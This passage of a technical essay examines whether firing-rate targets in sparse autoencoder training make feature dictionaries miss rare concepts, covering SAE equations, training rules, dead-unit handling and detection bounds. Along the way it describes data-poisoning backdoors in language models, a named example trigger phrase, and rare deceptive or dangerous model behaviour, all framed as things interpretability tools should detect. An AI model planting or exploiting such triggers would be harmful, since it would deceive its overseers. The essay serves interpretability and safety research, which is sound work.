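# Do firing-rate targets make feature dictionaries miss rare, safety-relevant concepts?

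## Feature dictionaries, firing rates and what it means to miss a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into parts a person can name. For every token the language model reads (a word or a fragment of one), each layer produces an activation vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and a single coordinate rarely has just one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a coordinate in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An SAE trained on such vectors yields a feature dictionary, which is a large set of units, each with its own direction in the activation space and each ideally standing for one concept. Safety researchers would like those concepts to include,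 for example, deception or a trigger (an input pattern that switches on a behaviour that training has hidden in the model).

Some training methods push every unit towards a chosen firing rate, such as one token in a thousand. The idea has a long history in models of the brain. If every unit has to fire near the target rate, the dictionary may have no units for concepts that almost never occur, and these may include some safety-relevant ones.

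### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds a vector

The usual explanation for the muddled coordinates is superposition, in which the model uses more concept directions than its activation space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out that superposition helps only when each concept is rarely active, because otherwise the overlapping directions constantly interfere with one another. They aim to learn a dictionary with a close match for every direction the model uses.

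An SAE goes about this in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into one number per unit, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

For unit $i$ the encoder measures the overlap between $x$ and a weight vector $w_i$, adds a bias $b_i$, and replaces anything negative with zero (that is all ReLU does). The decoder multiplies the unit's direction $d_i$ by its activation $z_i$, adds up the results and adds a constant vector $c$. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, trained their SAEs to minimise the average of

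$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \|d_i\|.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every activation, so most units stay at zero on most tokens. The loss doesn't refer to concepts, so somebody has to check afterwards whether a unit matches one.

A toy example with two dimensions and three units illustrates both equations. Let the directions be $d_1=(1,\,0)$, $d_2=(-0.6,\,0.8)$ and $d_3=(-0.6,\,-0.8)$, let the encoder weights be the same vectors, and set the biases and $c$ to zero. Suppose the model represents concept 2 with strength 2, which gives $x=(-1.2,\,1.6)$. The overlaps with the three units are −1.2, 2.0 and −0.56, so only unit 2 fires, and the decoder's output, $2\times(-0.6,\,0.8)$, equals $x$ exactly. Adding concept 1 with strength 1 changes $x$ to $(-0.2,\,1.6)$ and the overlaps to −0.2, 1.4 and −1.16. Unit 1 does not fire even though concept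 1 is present, and the decoder's output is a distance of 0.8 from $x$. Three concepts fit into two dimensions well enough as long as they seldom occur together.

### Rates, frequencies and L0

A unit fires on a token when its activation is above zero. Its firing rate $p$ is the share of tokens on which it fires; over $N$ tokens,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[z_i(x) > 0],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it does not. The literature has several names for this quantity. Bricken and colleagues call it feature density, and Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, call it activation frequency. Concept frequency $f$ is a fact about the text instead: the share of tokens in a dataset on which the concept is present, whatever any dictionary makes of it.

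L0 is the average number of units that fire on a token. One can count firings token by token or unit by unit, and the total is the same:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i(x)>0] = \sum_i p_i.$$

Firing rates therefore sum to L0, the average number of units that fire per token. If 65,536 units have equal rates and L0 is 64, each unit must fire on 64/65,536 of tokens, or about one in a thousand. In the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 units fired on an average token, so the mean firing rate was below one token in 3,500 for the dictionary with roughly 1 million units and below one in 110,000 for the one with roughly 34 million.

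Mean firing rates don't show how much rates vary between units. About 65% of the units in the largest of those dictionaries were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as not firing once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A healthy unit for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would also fail this test about nine times in ten. However, a very low rate is not evidence that a unit represents a rare concept. Bricken and colleagues often found that their units' firing rates formed two clusters. In one of their dictionaries, the clusters were near one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Nearly all the units in the higher-rate cluster were interpretable, but almost none in the lower-rate cluster were, and they suspect that the lower-rate cluster is an artefact of training.

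Two further measures connect a unit to a concept. Precision is the share of the unit's firings that occur where the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit fires. One of Bricken and colleagues' units responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit fires, so its precision is 81%. Its recall is below 100%, because in a random sample of text it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-". A different Arabic unit fired on exactly those tokens. Precision times $p$ and recall times $f$ are equal, since both give the share of tokens on which the unit fires and the concept is present. Because recall cannot exceed 100%, the Arabic unit can fire on at most 0.16% of tokens.

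### The case against a firing-rate target

Rearranging that equality gives the worry its strongest form:

$$\text{precision} = \text{recall}\times\frac{f}{p} \;\le\; \frac{f}{p}.$$

If a unit must fire on 0.1% of tokens and a concept occurs on one token in a million, at least 999 of every 1,000 firings will be on tokens without the concept, even if the unit catches every occurrence. A unit that must fire far more often than a concept occurs therefore cannot be reserved for that concept. More data or better optimisation cannot change this, because it follows from the two rates alone.

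The toy example shows where the surplus firings can come from. On $x=(-1.2,\,1.6)$, a pure case of concept 2, unit 3 had an overlap of −0.56 and did not fire. Suppose concept 3 hardly ever occurs, and training raises the unit's bias to 0.6 to increase its firing rate. Its activation on $x$ is now 0.04, so it fires weakly on a concept it does not represent. Chen and colleagues, whose method adjusts biases according to how often units fire, use the example of cats and marmosets to acknowledge that a single rate for all units "could either suppress rare features or overwhelm common ones".

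A dangerous concept can occur only about once per billion training tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents to train a model of 13 billion parameters to write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the model's 260 billion training tokens, and each contained the trigger once. At that frequency, a unit held to firing on 0.1% of tokens can detect the trigger with a precision of at most one in a million.

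The bound applies to fewer cases than it seems to, though. It counts every firing above zero, however weak, but stronger firings can be more reliable. When the Arabic unit was barely active, only 25% of its firings were on Arabic script, compared with 98% above an activation of 5. If an over-driven unit's surplus firings are all faint, ignoring the faint ones may still give a usable detector. The argument also requires training to push up the rate of units that fire too rarely. A cap only pushes down units that fire too often, so it does not affect the marmoset unit.

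### Three kinds of rarity

The $f$ in the bound is specific to the data used to train the dictionary. A firing-rate target conflicts directly with a concept's frequency only when the concept is present in that data at a low frequency.

A rare concept can also be absent from the SAE's training data, which is usually a much smaller sample than the language model's corpus and may come from another source. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors, where a one-in-a-billion trigger would appear about eight times, if at all. If the trigger never appears, the SAE has no examples from which to learn a dedicated unit, with or without a firing-rate target. Other units may still respond if the model represents the trigger partly through directions that it also uses for ordinary text. The difference between rare and absent triggers matters when interpreting experiments. In *LLM Forensics*,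 for instance, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on data with about 0.02%, about 1%, and no triggered examples.

Finally, a behaviour may be rare in deployment even when text about it is common. Text about lying is common, and Templeton and colleagues found units for lying, deception and power-seeking, but warned that knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying and from actually lying. A model might actually lie only once in a million conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers safely throughout a small beta test, then reveals dangerous information among billions of requests. A model that passes ten thousand tests without failure could still have a failure rate of about 0.03%, which is 300,000 failures in a billion requests. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before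 Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026), most evaluations provide little information about such rates, so it estimates them by running a model on deployment-like conversations before release. Even this method has limited resolution for sufficiently rare behaviours, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes.

A firing-rate target does no direct harm in this last case, because the dictionary may have seen the concept thousands of times. But the unit can still make a poor alarm, because most of its alarms can be false. If it fires wrongly on one conversation in a thousand, and correctly on the one in a million that matters, it produces about a thousand false alarms for each true one.

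### Four ways to miss a concept

Missing a concept matters most when nobody knows to look for it, because browsing a dictionary won't reveal what it lacks. Someone who already suspects a particular trigger can test for it directly. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs do poorly against simple baselines when the concept is known beforehand, and that their real strength is finding concepts nobody had specified.

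The most obvious way for a dictionary to miss a concept is to have no unit with the concept's direction. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) define this precisely in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. A dictionary recovers a concept's direction if some unit's direction has an inner product with it above a chosen level $\eta$ (both vectors having length 1). It recovers the concept's activation if, for some unit and some threshold, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) exceeds $\eta$. A unit can pass one test and fail the other. Unit 3 with its raised bias, for example, still points exactly along $d_3$, and only its firings are wrong. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a case where the unit is missing altogether. In a dataset of bird photographs, purple underparts occurred in so few pictures that the SAE never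 learned a unit for them.

A concept can also share a unit with others. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs on text embeddings, which are single vectors for whole passages. In a dictionary of 4,096 units, one unit fired for mathematical transforms, for electrical transformers and for a question about whether autobots are stronger than decepticons. In a dictionary of 131,072 units, separate units covered these. The small dictionary still contains the information, but someone who sees the shared unit fire cannot tell which meaning is present. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also warn against reading an inactive unit as absent information, because a more specialised unit may fire in place of a broader one for some inputs.

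A good unit can also have a wrong label, or no label. Because there are millions of units, researchers use a language model to label each one by proposing what the texts that strongly activate it have in common. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat these labels as hypotheses. They rate a label as weak evidence if it is based only on selected activating examples. For strong evidence, the label must also predict when the unit does not activate on similar texts that lack the concept. Rare concepts are especially likely to be mislabelled, because the sample of text used for labelling may contain no instance of them. The label can then only describe whatever else activates the unit.

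In the remaining kind of failure, a unit detects a concept but has no influence on the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues found many units that fired reliably on a trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the behaviour it caused. Such a unit can still give an auditor a warning, but for an engineer who wants to remove the behaviour, the dictionary has missed what drives it.

### What "systematically" would require

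Dictionaries miss rare concepts even without a firing-rate target. A dictionary of $m$ units can reserve a unit for at most $m$ concepts, and training for accurate reconstruction favors the common ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that, under certain assumptions about how concepts combine, a well-trained SAE recovers every concept whose frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all concepts beyond the $m$ most common. As $m$ grows, that combined frequency falls, so the guarantee covers rarer concepts. The theorem involves no rate target, so a targeted dictionary's failure to learn some rare concepts does not prove that the target is at fault.

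To tell whether a firing-rate target makes a dictionary miss rare concepts, we need to compare dictionaries trained with and without one. Let $R_0(f)$ be the share of concepts of frequency $f$ that a dictionary recovers without a target, and $R_T(f)$ the share it recovers with one. The target causes a systematic loss of rare concepts if the gap $R_0(f)-R_T(f)$ is positive and widens as $f$ falls. A positive gap of the same size at every frequency would mean that the dictionary is worse overall, but not biased against rare concepts.

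Everything else has to match: the data, the number of units and L0. L0 is easy to neglect because setting a target rate for each unit also fixes the sum of the rates, which is L0. It can greatly affect how many directions an SAE recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on synthetic data with known directions in which an SAE that kept 20 units active per input recovered 98.4% of the directions, and one that kept 50 active recovered 23.4%.

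When concepts are so rare that the ordinary dictionary recovers none of them, $R_0$ is zero and a firing-rate target cannot make recovery worse. Any damage should therefore appear among concepts that are common enough for an ordinary SAE to learn but well below the target rate. Even for these concepts, a target could either reduce or improve recovery, since reviving dead units would give the dictionary more units for learning rare concepts.

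## How training rules set how often each unit fires

A firing-rate target pushes a unit's rate down when the unit fires too often and up when it fires too rarely. Many rules for training SAEs push in only one of these directions, and the most common ones push in neither. Papers describe all of these rules as ways to control "sparsity", but their direction matters because the bound precision ≤ f/p is a problem for rare concepts only when something keeps the firing rate p high.

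### Rules that limit only total activity

The second term of the SAE loss, called an L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all activations. It limits the total activity on a token, regardless of which units are active. Its drawbacks are that getting a particular L0 takes trial and error with λ and that it shrinks every activation, including the correct ones.

TopK drops the penalty. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, tried the rule on images, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million units. The encoder computes a value for every unit, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

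$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})).$$

L0 is then simply k, and the main loss needs only the reconstruction error. BatchTopK pools a batch of B tokens and keeps the kB largest activations in the whole pool, so a difficult token can use more units than an easy one. (Mutual Choice, a rule from Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, is nearly identical.)

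JumpReLU gives each unit its own threshold and zeroes any activation below it. In the toy example, training raised unit 3's bias to 0.6, and the unit then fired at 0.04 on a concept it does not represent. A threshold of 0.1 would have set that activation to zero. The thresholds are learned in training under a penalty on L0, the number of active units, rather than on the sum of their activations.

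None of these rules sets a rate for an individual unit. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, show this for the L0 penalty by averaging it over a batch. With m units and a mean firing rate of $\bar p$,

$$\lambda L_0 = \lambda \sum_i p_i = \lambda m \bar p .$$

The penalty depends only on the mean firing rate across units, so two units that each fire on 0.1% of tokens incur the same penalty as one that fires on 0.1999% and one that fires on 0.0001%. TopK also constrains only the mean, because k fixes L0.

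How often a unit fires still depends on the units it competes with. When Makhzani and Frey trained on handwritten digits with a small k (15) from the start, a few units ranked in the top k early, training reinforced them, and the others never changed. To avoid this, they started at k = 100 and lowered it to 15 over the first half of training.

Units' firing rates vary widely when training doesn't constrain them. Ayonrinde ranked the units of a dictionary released by Gao and colleagues from most to least active and found that their rates roughly follow Zipf's law, the power law that also describes word frequencies in English. Any rule that gives all units the same rate therefore produces a very different distribution from ordinary training.

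### Two-sided targets on average activation

The classic target is older than SAEs for language models, and it resembles homeostatic models of cortex, in which each neuron returns to a set average rate. Charte, Charte and colleagues (2018), in *A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion*, give the usual form. For each unit, take the average activation $\hat\rho_i$ over the training data, choose a desired value ρ, and add to the loss

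$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\hat\rho_i) = \rho \ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_i} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_i},$$

summed over all units and multiplied by a weight λ. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the two distributions belong to coins, one that lands "on" with probability ρ and one that does so with probability $\hat\rho_i$. The penalty is zero when the two are equal and positive on both sides.

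With a target of ρ = 0.001, a unit whose average is ten times too high, at 0.01, has a penalty of 0.0067, the sum of the two terms −0.0023 and 0.0090. For a unit ten times too low, at 0.0001, the terms are 0.0023 and −0.0009, and the penalty is 0.0014. A unit that fires on one token in a million has a penalty of 0.0059, almost as large as the penalty for firing ten times too often. Below the target, each further tenfold drop adds about 0.0023. The penalty has no upper limit as the average approaches zero, but it grows slowly, so whether it can make a rare unit fire more often depends on λ and on how much the unit contributes to reconstruction.

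The formula controls average activation, which equals the firing rate only if activations are always 0 or 1. A unit with outputs between 0 and 1 can average 0.001 by outputting 1 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, or by outputting 0.001 on every token. With ReLU units the average can exceed 1, which makes the second logarithm undefined. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) lists this problem with ReLU units among the penalty's defects, and adds that a good λ is hard to find and that the penalty works only for certain values of ρ.

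### Fixed shares of the data

Makhzani and Frey's alternative, which they call lifetime sparsity, gives every unit the same fixed share of the training examples. After the encoder has processed a batch, each unit keeps the largest k percent of its own activations and sets the others to zero. With 100 images and a share of 5%, each unit keeps its activations on five images. Unlike TopK, which compares different units on one input, lifetime sparsity compares one unit's activations across inputs. Stronger activations in other units therefore can't prevent a unit from firing, and every unit receives updates from every batch.

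The rule is looser than a strict target in two ways. It selects activations after a ReLU, so a unit with only three positive activations in the batch can keep at most three. Makhzani and Frey also switch the rule off after training, so the finished network's firing rates can differ from the share.

The size of the share affects what the units learn. In an image version that also restricted where in the picture each unit could fire, training without lifetime sparsity produced small local patterns that contributed to every digit. A share of 20% produced what Makhzani and Frey call "rare but useful features", which improved classification. At 5%, the patterns became too rare and too diverse to break digits into parts. A low enough target can therefore encourage rarer features, at least on images of the ten digits.

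Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAEs bring fixed shares to language models. For every batch, unit i fires on the $s_i$ tokens where its value is highest. Ayonrinde tried equal shares and found them clearly worse, so the version the paper adopts uses a power law:

$$s_i \propto \frac{1}{(i+\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

Here i is the unit's rank by firing rate. For the small language model GPT-2, Ayonrinde estimated α ≈ 1.0 and β ≈ 6.8. In a dictionary of 6,144 units with a mean rate of 0.8%, if all units fired equally often, each would fire on about 12 tokens in a batch of 1,536. Under the power law, the top-ranked unit fires on about 94% of tokens and the lowest-ranked on 0.12%, or about two tokens per batch. These rates vary much more, but even the lowest is over a thousand times the frequency of a one-in-a-million concept.

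The power law beat equal shares by more than 10% in loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Ayonrinde takes the gap as further evidence that features are not equally common. The gap is weak evidence about rare concepts, because a concept that occurs once in a million tokens hardly affects an average over all tokens.

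The order of training matters too. Ayonrinde first trains with Mutual Choice, which leaves rates free, and imposes the shares only in a final fine-tuning phase. Common units can thus receive large shares and rare ones small shares. (Group Bias Adaptation, the method of Chen and colleagues, also uses unequal targets, which it spreads over several frequency bands.)

Ayonrinde reports no dead units, but the rule nearly guarantees this because it makes every unit fire on the tokens where it scores highest, whether or not the unit has learned a concept. The rule also makes L0, the average number of units active per token, very high in large dictionaries. If each of 34 million units fired once per 1,536 tokens, L0 would be about 22,000. Keeping L0 low in larger dictionaries requires either far larger batches or allowing some units not to fire in every batch.

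### Caps on units that fire too often

Some units in JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries fire on more than 10% of tokens, and many of these have no obvious meaning. To remove them, Smith and colleagues added a term to the L0 penalty that grows with the square of each unit's rate. Up to a constant, the new penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_0$ sets the rate at which the squared term begins to dominate. Its effect is easiest to see in the cost of a little extra firing, which is proportional to $1+2p_i/p_0$. With $p_0=0.1$, that cost is eleven times the ordinary L0 cost for a unit that fires on half of all tokens. For a unit that fires on one token in 10,000, it is only 0.2% higher. The term pushes frequent units down and leaves rare ones almost alone.

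Smith and colleagues also considered penalising the squared rates alone, and their reason for rejecting this shows how easily a cap can become a target. The mean of the squares splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i^2 = \bar p^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

Fixing L0 also fixes the mean rate, and only the variance of the rates can fall. The variance is smallest when every unit fires at the mean rate. Extra firing by a rare unit then adds almost no penalty, so few units end up with high or low rates. This acts as a two-sided target, although nobody has chosen a value of ρ. The ordinary L0 term prevents this by keeping a minimum penalty on every firing.

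In tests on dictionaries of about 131,000 units, trained on the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the combined penalty removed most high-frequency units but hardly changed the rest of the distribution. It also made reconstruction slightly worse. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was an improvement, for two reasons that have little to do with rare concepts. Some frequent units may represent real directions that nobody has managed to interpret, and the penalty may just split one meaningless frequent unit into several less frequent ones.

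### Floors under silent units

Ordinary training cannot revive a unit that never fires, because its encoder weights receive no gradient from the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of units stop firing when no countermeasures were used. Firing-rate floors are meant to bring these units back.

Bricken and colleagues resampled dead units during training. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they looked for units that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. Each step used 8,192 activation vectors, so a unit counted as dead after about 102 million tokens without firing. (Ayonrinde gives the threshold as 10 million, but Bricken and colleagues' account of the procedure implies ten times that.) They then replaced each dead unit's direction with that of an input the SAE reconstructed badly, choosing inputs with probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss.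 They also gave the unit small encoder weights so that it would fire only weakly at first.

How rare could a concept be before its unit risked replacement? If the unit catches every occurrence, and occurrences are independent, the chance that it stays silent for N tokens is

$$(1-f)^N \approx e^{-fN}.$$

To have a 95% chance of passing one check with N = 102 million, a unit needs its concept to occur at least once per 34 million tokens or so on average. For the same chance of passing all four checks, the concept must occur about once per 23 million. A unit for a one-in-a-billion trigger, like those in the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues, would be silent at any given check 90% of the time and would pass all four in about one of 10,000 runs. But the checks stopped a tenth of the way through the million-step run, so they would not have affected a unit that learned the trigger later.

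Gao and colleagues use a stricter threshold, counting a unit as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, but they intervene less on dead units. Their auxiliary loss takes the reconstruction error $e = x-\hat x$, uses the dead units that respond most strongly to produce a reconstruction $\hat e$ of that error, and penalises $\|e-\hat e\|^2$. The resulting gradient pushes these units towards representing whatever the dictionary currently reconstructs badly. With this loss and encoder weights initialised as a copy of the decoder's, only 7% of the units in their 16-million-unit dictionary were dead.

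A concept that occurs once in 3.3 million tokens has a 95% chance of appearing in any given stretch of 10 million. But training on GPT-4 ran for 40 billion tokens, which gives many chances for a longer gap. For a 95% chance of never being counted as dead, a unit's concept would have to occur about once in 700,000 tokens. A unit counted as dead is not necessarily lost, since it keeps its weights and stops being counted as dead as soon as it fires again, but the auxiliary loss can pull its direction away from the rare concept in the meantime.

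The evidence so far suggests that few of the units near these limits hold rare concepts. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of units that each fired on about one token in 10 million. At that rate, a unit would have fired about ten times between checks, so resampling mostly left the cluster alone. Almost none of these units were interpretable, and more of them went dead with longer training. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another small model, found no dead units, but more than half of the dictionary's units formed a cluster in which each fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these units had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The direction reappeared when Nanda retrained from different random starting points, which suggests that it reflects something real in the model rather than an accident of training, though Nanda could not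 work out what it meant.

Many dead units never represented a concept. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces much of the problem to the starting weights. If the average activation vector is large compared with the variation between tokens, units that point away from it are below zero on every input from the first step. Subtracting the average cut the share of units dead at the start from 98% to under 5% for the protein model AlphaFold3. The auxiliary loss does little for these units and mainly helps those that are positive on some inputs but too small for TopK to keep. Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries with no dead units for the language models they tested.

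A floor on firing rate can also depend on a unit's rank. Ayonrinde adds a second auxiliary loss for "dying" units, meaning those in the least active quarter of the dictionary that also fire at under 60% of the rate the power law predicts. This seems riskier for rare concepts than a rule that targets units only after a long enough silence, because a unit can fire reliably on a rare concept and still count as dying if the power law predicts a higher rate for its rank.

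### Which rules large dictionaries use now

The largest recent public release with a rule for individual units uses a cap. Google DeepMind (2025) published Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with dictionaries for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe two penalties. The main one is two-sided, but it applies to the number of active units:

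$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(\|z\|_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2 .$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ is the number of active units and $L_0^\star$ is the desired number, between 10 and 150 for the single-layer SAEs. The second penalty applies to units that fire often. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the models in the release used both penalties. With the second penalty, no unit fired on more than 10% of tokens. Most units fired at low rates, and the distribution of rates had a long tail.

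A target L0 sets the average number of units that fire per token without fixing how often each one fires. In a dictionary with about a million units, an L0 of 10 means that units fire on about one token in 100,000 on average, but an individual unit can fire once in a billion tokens as long as others make up the total. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses a penalty based on a target L0 to train JumpReLU dictionaries with up to 1,048,576 units. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also sets a target L0, of 80 or 160, in JumpReLU dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and describes no rule for individual units.

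Research papers show a similar pattern. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares 90 SAEs trained with L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a variant called Gated, at six levels of L0. It gives the auxiliary loss a weight of 1/32 in the TopK and BatchTopK runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trains BatchTopK dictionaries and compares them with the original Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) still uses the old L1 penalty, for dictionaries of 16,384 units on six language models. Older releases also stay in use for years. In November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured dictionaries from the original Gemma Scope and from Llama Scope, both released in 2024.

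None of these releases or papers describes a two-sided target for each unit, though the examples are not exhaustive and companies may train internal dictionaries differently. Two-sided targets appear in proposals for new methods, such as Feature Choice and Group Bias Adaptation, so the direct conflict between a unit's target and a rare concept is currently mostly a risk of adopting those methods. In a typical public dictionary, upward pressure on firing rates more likely comes from a floor, which acts only on units that have not fired for millions of tokens.

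## What happens to a unit whose target does not match its concept

If a two-sided target requires each unit to fire once per ten thousand tokens, the unit closest to a concept that occurs once per million tokens has to fire a hundred times as often as the concept occurs. How much of a problem this is depends on whether we count all firings equally or also consider how strong each one is.

### Limits on an on/off detector

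The harsher reading treats a unit as either on or off. Let $h$ be the share of tokens on which the unit fires and the concept is present. Precision is $h/p$, recall is $h/f$, and $h$ cannot exceed either $f$ or $p$. This gives the earlier bound on precision and a matching one on recall:

$$\text{precision} \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{f}{p}\right), \qquad \text{recall} \le \min\!\left(1, \frac{p}{f}\right).$$

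The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{f+p} \le \frac{2\min(f,p)}{f+p}.$$

With $f$ at one in a million and $p$ at one in ten thousand, precision is at most 1% and F1 at most about 0.02, even if the unit fires on every occurrence of the concept. If $f$ is instead 100 times $p$, recall is at most 1% and the limit on F1 is the same, because it depends only on the ratio of the two rates. An F1 of 0.9 requires the rates to be within a factor of about 1.2, and an F1 of 0.5 requires them to be within a factor of three.

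The rates $f$ and $p$ have to come from the same data. Antoun and colleagues count any activation above zero as a firing when they score their trigger units, so the limits apply to their F1 scores if $f$ and $p$ are measured on their test prompts rather than on ordinary text.

### Where the surplus firings go

In the example, the surplus firings may occur because the unit represents something broader. One trigger that Antoun and colleagues studied is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". A unit for Latin-looking phrases would fire on it every time and could be labeled correctly, but an auditor would learn nothing about a backdoor from that label.

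The unit could also respond to a bundle of unrelated concepts. A hundred concepts that each occur once per million tokens would together meet the target exactly. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a small experiment in which the SAE has too few units for two correlated concepts. The second concept is present 20% of the time when the first is present, and 10% of the time otherwise. The SAE mixed the two concepts under a weak L1 penalty but learned the first cleanly under a penalty a hundred times stronger, because responding to the second as well would have raised L0 slightly. A firing-rate target above the first concept's frequency would weaken this effect, since the extra firings would bring the unit closer to its target.

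The surplus firings may instead be mostly noise, like unit 3's faint firings in the toy example. This is the least harmful possibility, because the unit still points in the right direction.

### When the concept is more common than the target

If a concept occurs on 1% of tokens and every unit must fire on 0.1%, no unit can detect more than a tenth of the concept's occurrences, and covering them all takes at least ten units. These units would probably divide the concept by context, as the two Arabic-script units did. An auditor who knows all ten can restore recall by counting a firing of any of them as a detection. Combining units does not help with a concept rarer than the target, because it only adds firings.

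Units also divide concepts without a firing-rate target. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves this for a general concept and a more specific one, such as animals and marmosets. In a correct dictionary, both units fire on a marmoset. But if the marmoset unit's direction also includes the animal direction, the animal unit can stay silent on marmosets while the reconstruction remains perfect. The sparsity loss falls as the marmoset unit absorbs more of the animal direction. A gap in a common unit's recall is therefore weak evidence that a rate target caused it.

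One argument for equal firing rates is that, as Ayonrinde notes, a firing gives the most information about a token when all units fire equally often, provided that all features are about equally informative. But if ten units share one frequent concept, nine fewer units are available for other concepts, and rare concepts are the most likely to be left without a unit.

### Why strong firings can rescue a unit

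None of this yet shows that a mismatched target ruins a unit. Activations are graded, so a unit may fire faintly on 99 irrelevant tokens and strongly on the one that matters. Anyone who ignores activations below some higher threshold $t$ then gets the detector back. For a ReLU unit, the activation exceeds $t$ exactly when

$$w_i \cdot x > t - b_i,$$

so raising the threshold cancels an equal rise in the bias. If a target changed only the bias, it would do no lasting harm, however bad the F1 score looks at a threshold of zero. Lasting harm has to come from a change in the weights, and above all in the unit's direction.

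How well a threshold works also depends on how far the concept stands out. Chen and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes random concept directions, and under that assumption a unit's overlap with the activation vectors roughly follows a bell curve. A target firing rate of one in ten thousand puts the unit's cutoff 3.7 standard deviations above the average overlap, and a target of one in a million puts it about 4.75 above. Lowering the target a hundredfold therefore raises the cutoff by only about one standard deviation.

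If the concept, when present, produces an overlap of about 8 standard deviations, give or take one, a threshold of 6 catches about 98% of its occurrences and lets through about one irrelevant token in a billion, for a precision of 99.9%. If the overlap is only about 5, no threshold gives an F1 much above 0.56. A threshold of 5, for example, misses half the occurrences, and more than a third of its firings are false. An SAE trained without a target would do no better with the same direction. Both cases would be worse with real activations, which probably have more extreme values than a bell curve because some irrelevant tokens contain closely related concepts.

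The unit may still learn the right direction. Chen and colleagues' theory predicts that units can learn a concept of frequency $f$ with targets between $f$ and roughly $\sqrt{f}$, so the target for a one-in-a-million concept could be as high as about one in a thousand. The reconstruction loss also helps because it squares errors. For example, a concept might appear once in a million tokens, with strength 10, while its unit also fires on 99 other tokens with strength 0.5. Reconstructing the concept removes a squared error of 100, and the faint firings add at most about 25 ($99\times0.25$) if they are pure noise, so the unit still reduces the total error.

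A more common concept is a bigger threat to the unit's direction. Learning one with strength 3 on 100 tokens would remove a squared error of 900, so a unit that could learn either concept would reduce the loss more by learning the common one, with or without a target. The target lowers the value of learning the rare concept from 100 to about 75, which may change the outcome when the two concepts are close in value but seems unlikely to in most cases.

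### When a higher threshold does not help

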